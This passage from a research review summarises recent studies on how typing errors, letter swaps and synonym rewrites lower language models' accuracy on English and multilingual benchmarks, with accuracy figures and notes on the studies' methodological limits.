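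The kind of typing error also affects accuracy. In one test, Gemma 3 4B attempted maths problems in English, German, French and Hindi, with typing errors introduced at a rate of 70%. It got 38.8% right with MulTypo's errors, 16.4% with mistakes taken from Wikipedia's edit history, and 12.0% with the simpler program's errors. This may be because the models' training data contained more keyboard slips. But MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, and if the other two methods changed any, part of the gap would come from problems whose correct answer had changed.

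### Numbers and reasoning in newer models

In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put one keyboard slip or letter swap into each of 10% of the words in four English tests, which covered reading, common sense and school maths. They allowed these errors in numbers too. The models they tested included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in 2026.

| Model | Accuracy before | Keyboard slips | Letter swaps |
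|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, without reasoning | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9% | 73.2% | 70.2% |

GPT-5.4 was no more robust than GPT-4o to keyboard slips, and its accuracy fell further when it reasoned at length before answering. However, some of these losses occur because the typo changes the problem itself. On maths problems that four smaller models had solved in their original form, a character swap that hit a number led to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% when it hit only other words. If a swap turns 48 apples into 84, the problem has a new correct answer, but a model that gives that answer is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody could recover the original number from the altered text.

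Zhu and colleagues also found that broken tokens do not fully explain the damage. In a test of Llama 3.3 70B on 100 examples, look-alike errors of the kind that scanners make broke up more tokens than letter swaps did. Yet they reduced accuracy in maths only from 95% to 91%, while letter swaps reduced it to 79%. They suggest that the pieces left by scanning errors are more familiar to the model.

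### Synonyms in newer models

The broadest recent test of synonyms is also in English. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite test questions with synonyms and gave the same new versions to 23 models. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell by 7.7 points on average. Two models from 2025, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost 9.3 and 8.8 points. These losses are substantial given that the questions were rewritten only once, without a search for the synonyms most likely to cause errors.

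The rewriting went further than a careful synonym attack would, though. In a question about Abraham Maslow's view that some motives matter more for survival than others, the correct answer, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Goal-setting" became "Objective-establishing". Llama had been instructed to keep technical terms, but it replaced the theory's usual name. When the models had to find an answer in a passage, and the rewriting left that answer unchanged, their average score fell by only 3.4 points.

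Tests in several languages have not settled how synonym substitution compares with typing errors. In *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning*, Ioannou, Shiamishis and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini and Llama models from 2024 and 2025 on legal texts. They inserted random characters or replaced words with suggestions from a BERT model, usually in 30% of the tokens. They report that models remained vulnerable across languages, and that answers were more stable in languages with syntax similar to English. But a BERT model's suggestions are often not synonyms, and even a close synonym can change the legal meaning of a contract.

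*MGSM-Pro* (2026) covers nine languages and newer models, but it changes the names and numbers in maths problems, not the vocabulary. Closed models lost a median of 13.5 points in Twi, a language of Ghana, and 4.7 in Chinese. Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may be improving, though scores still fell more in low-resource languages.

None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026, and no multilingual test of synonym substitution on those models seems to have been published. The Polish comparison of WordNet substitutions with keyboard errors used models that are at least two years old and have at most 8 billion parameters.
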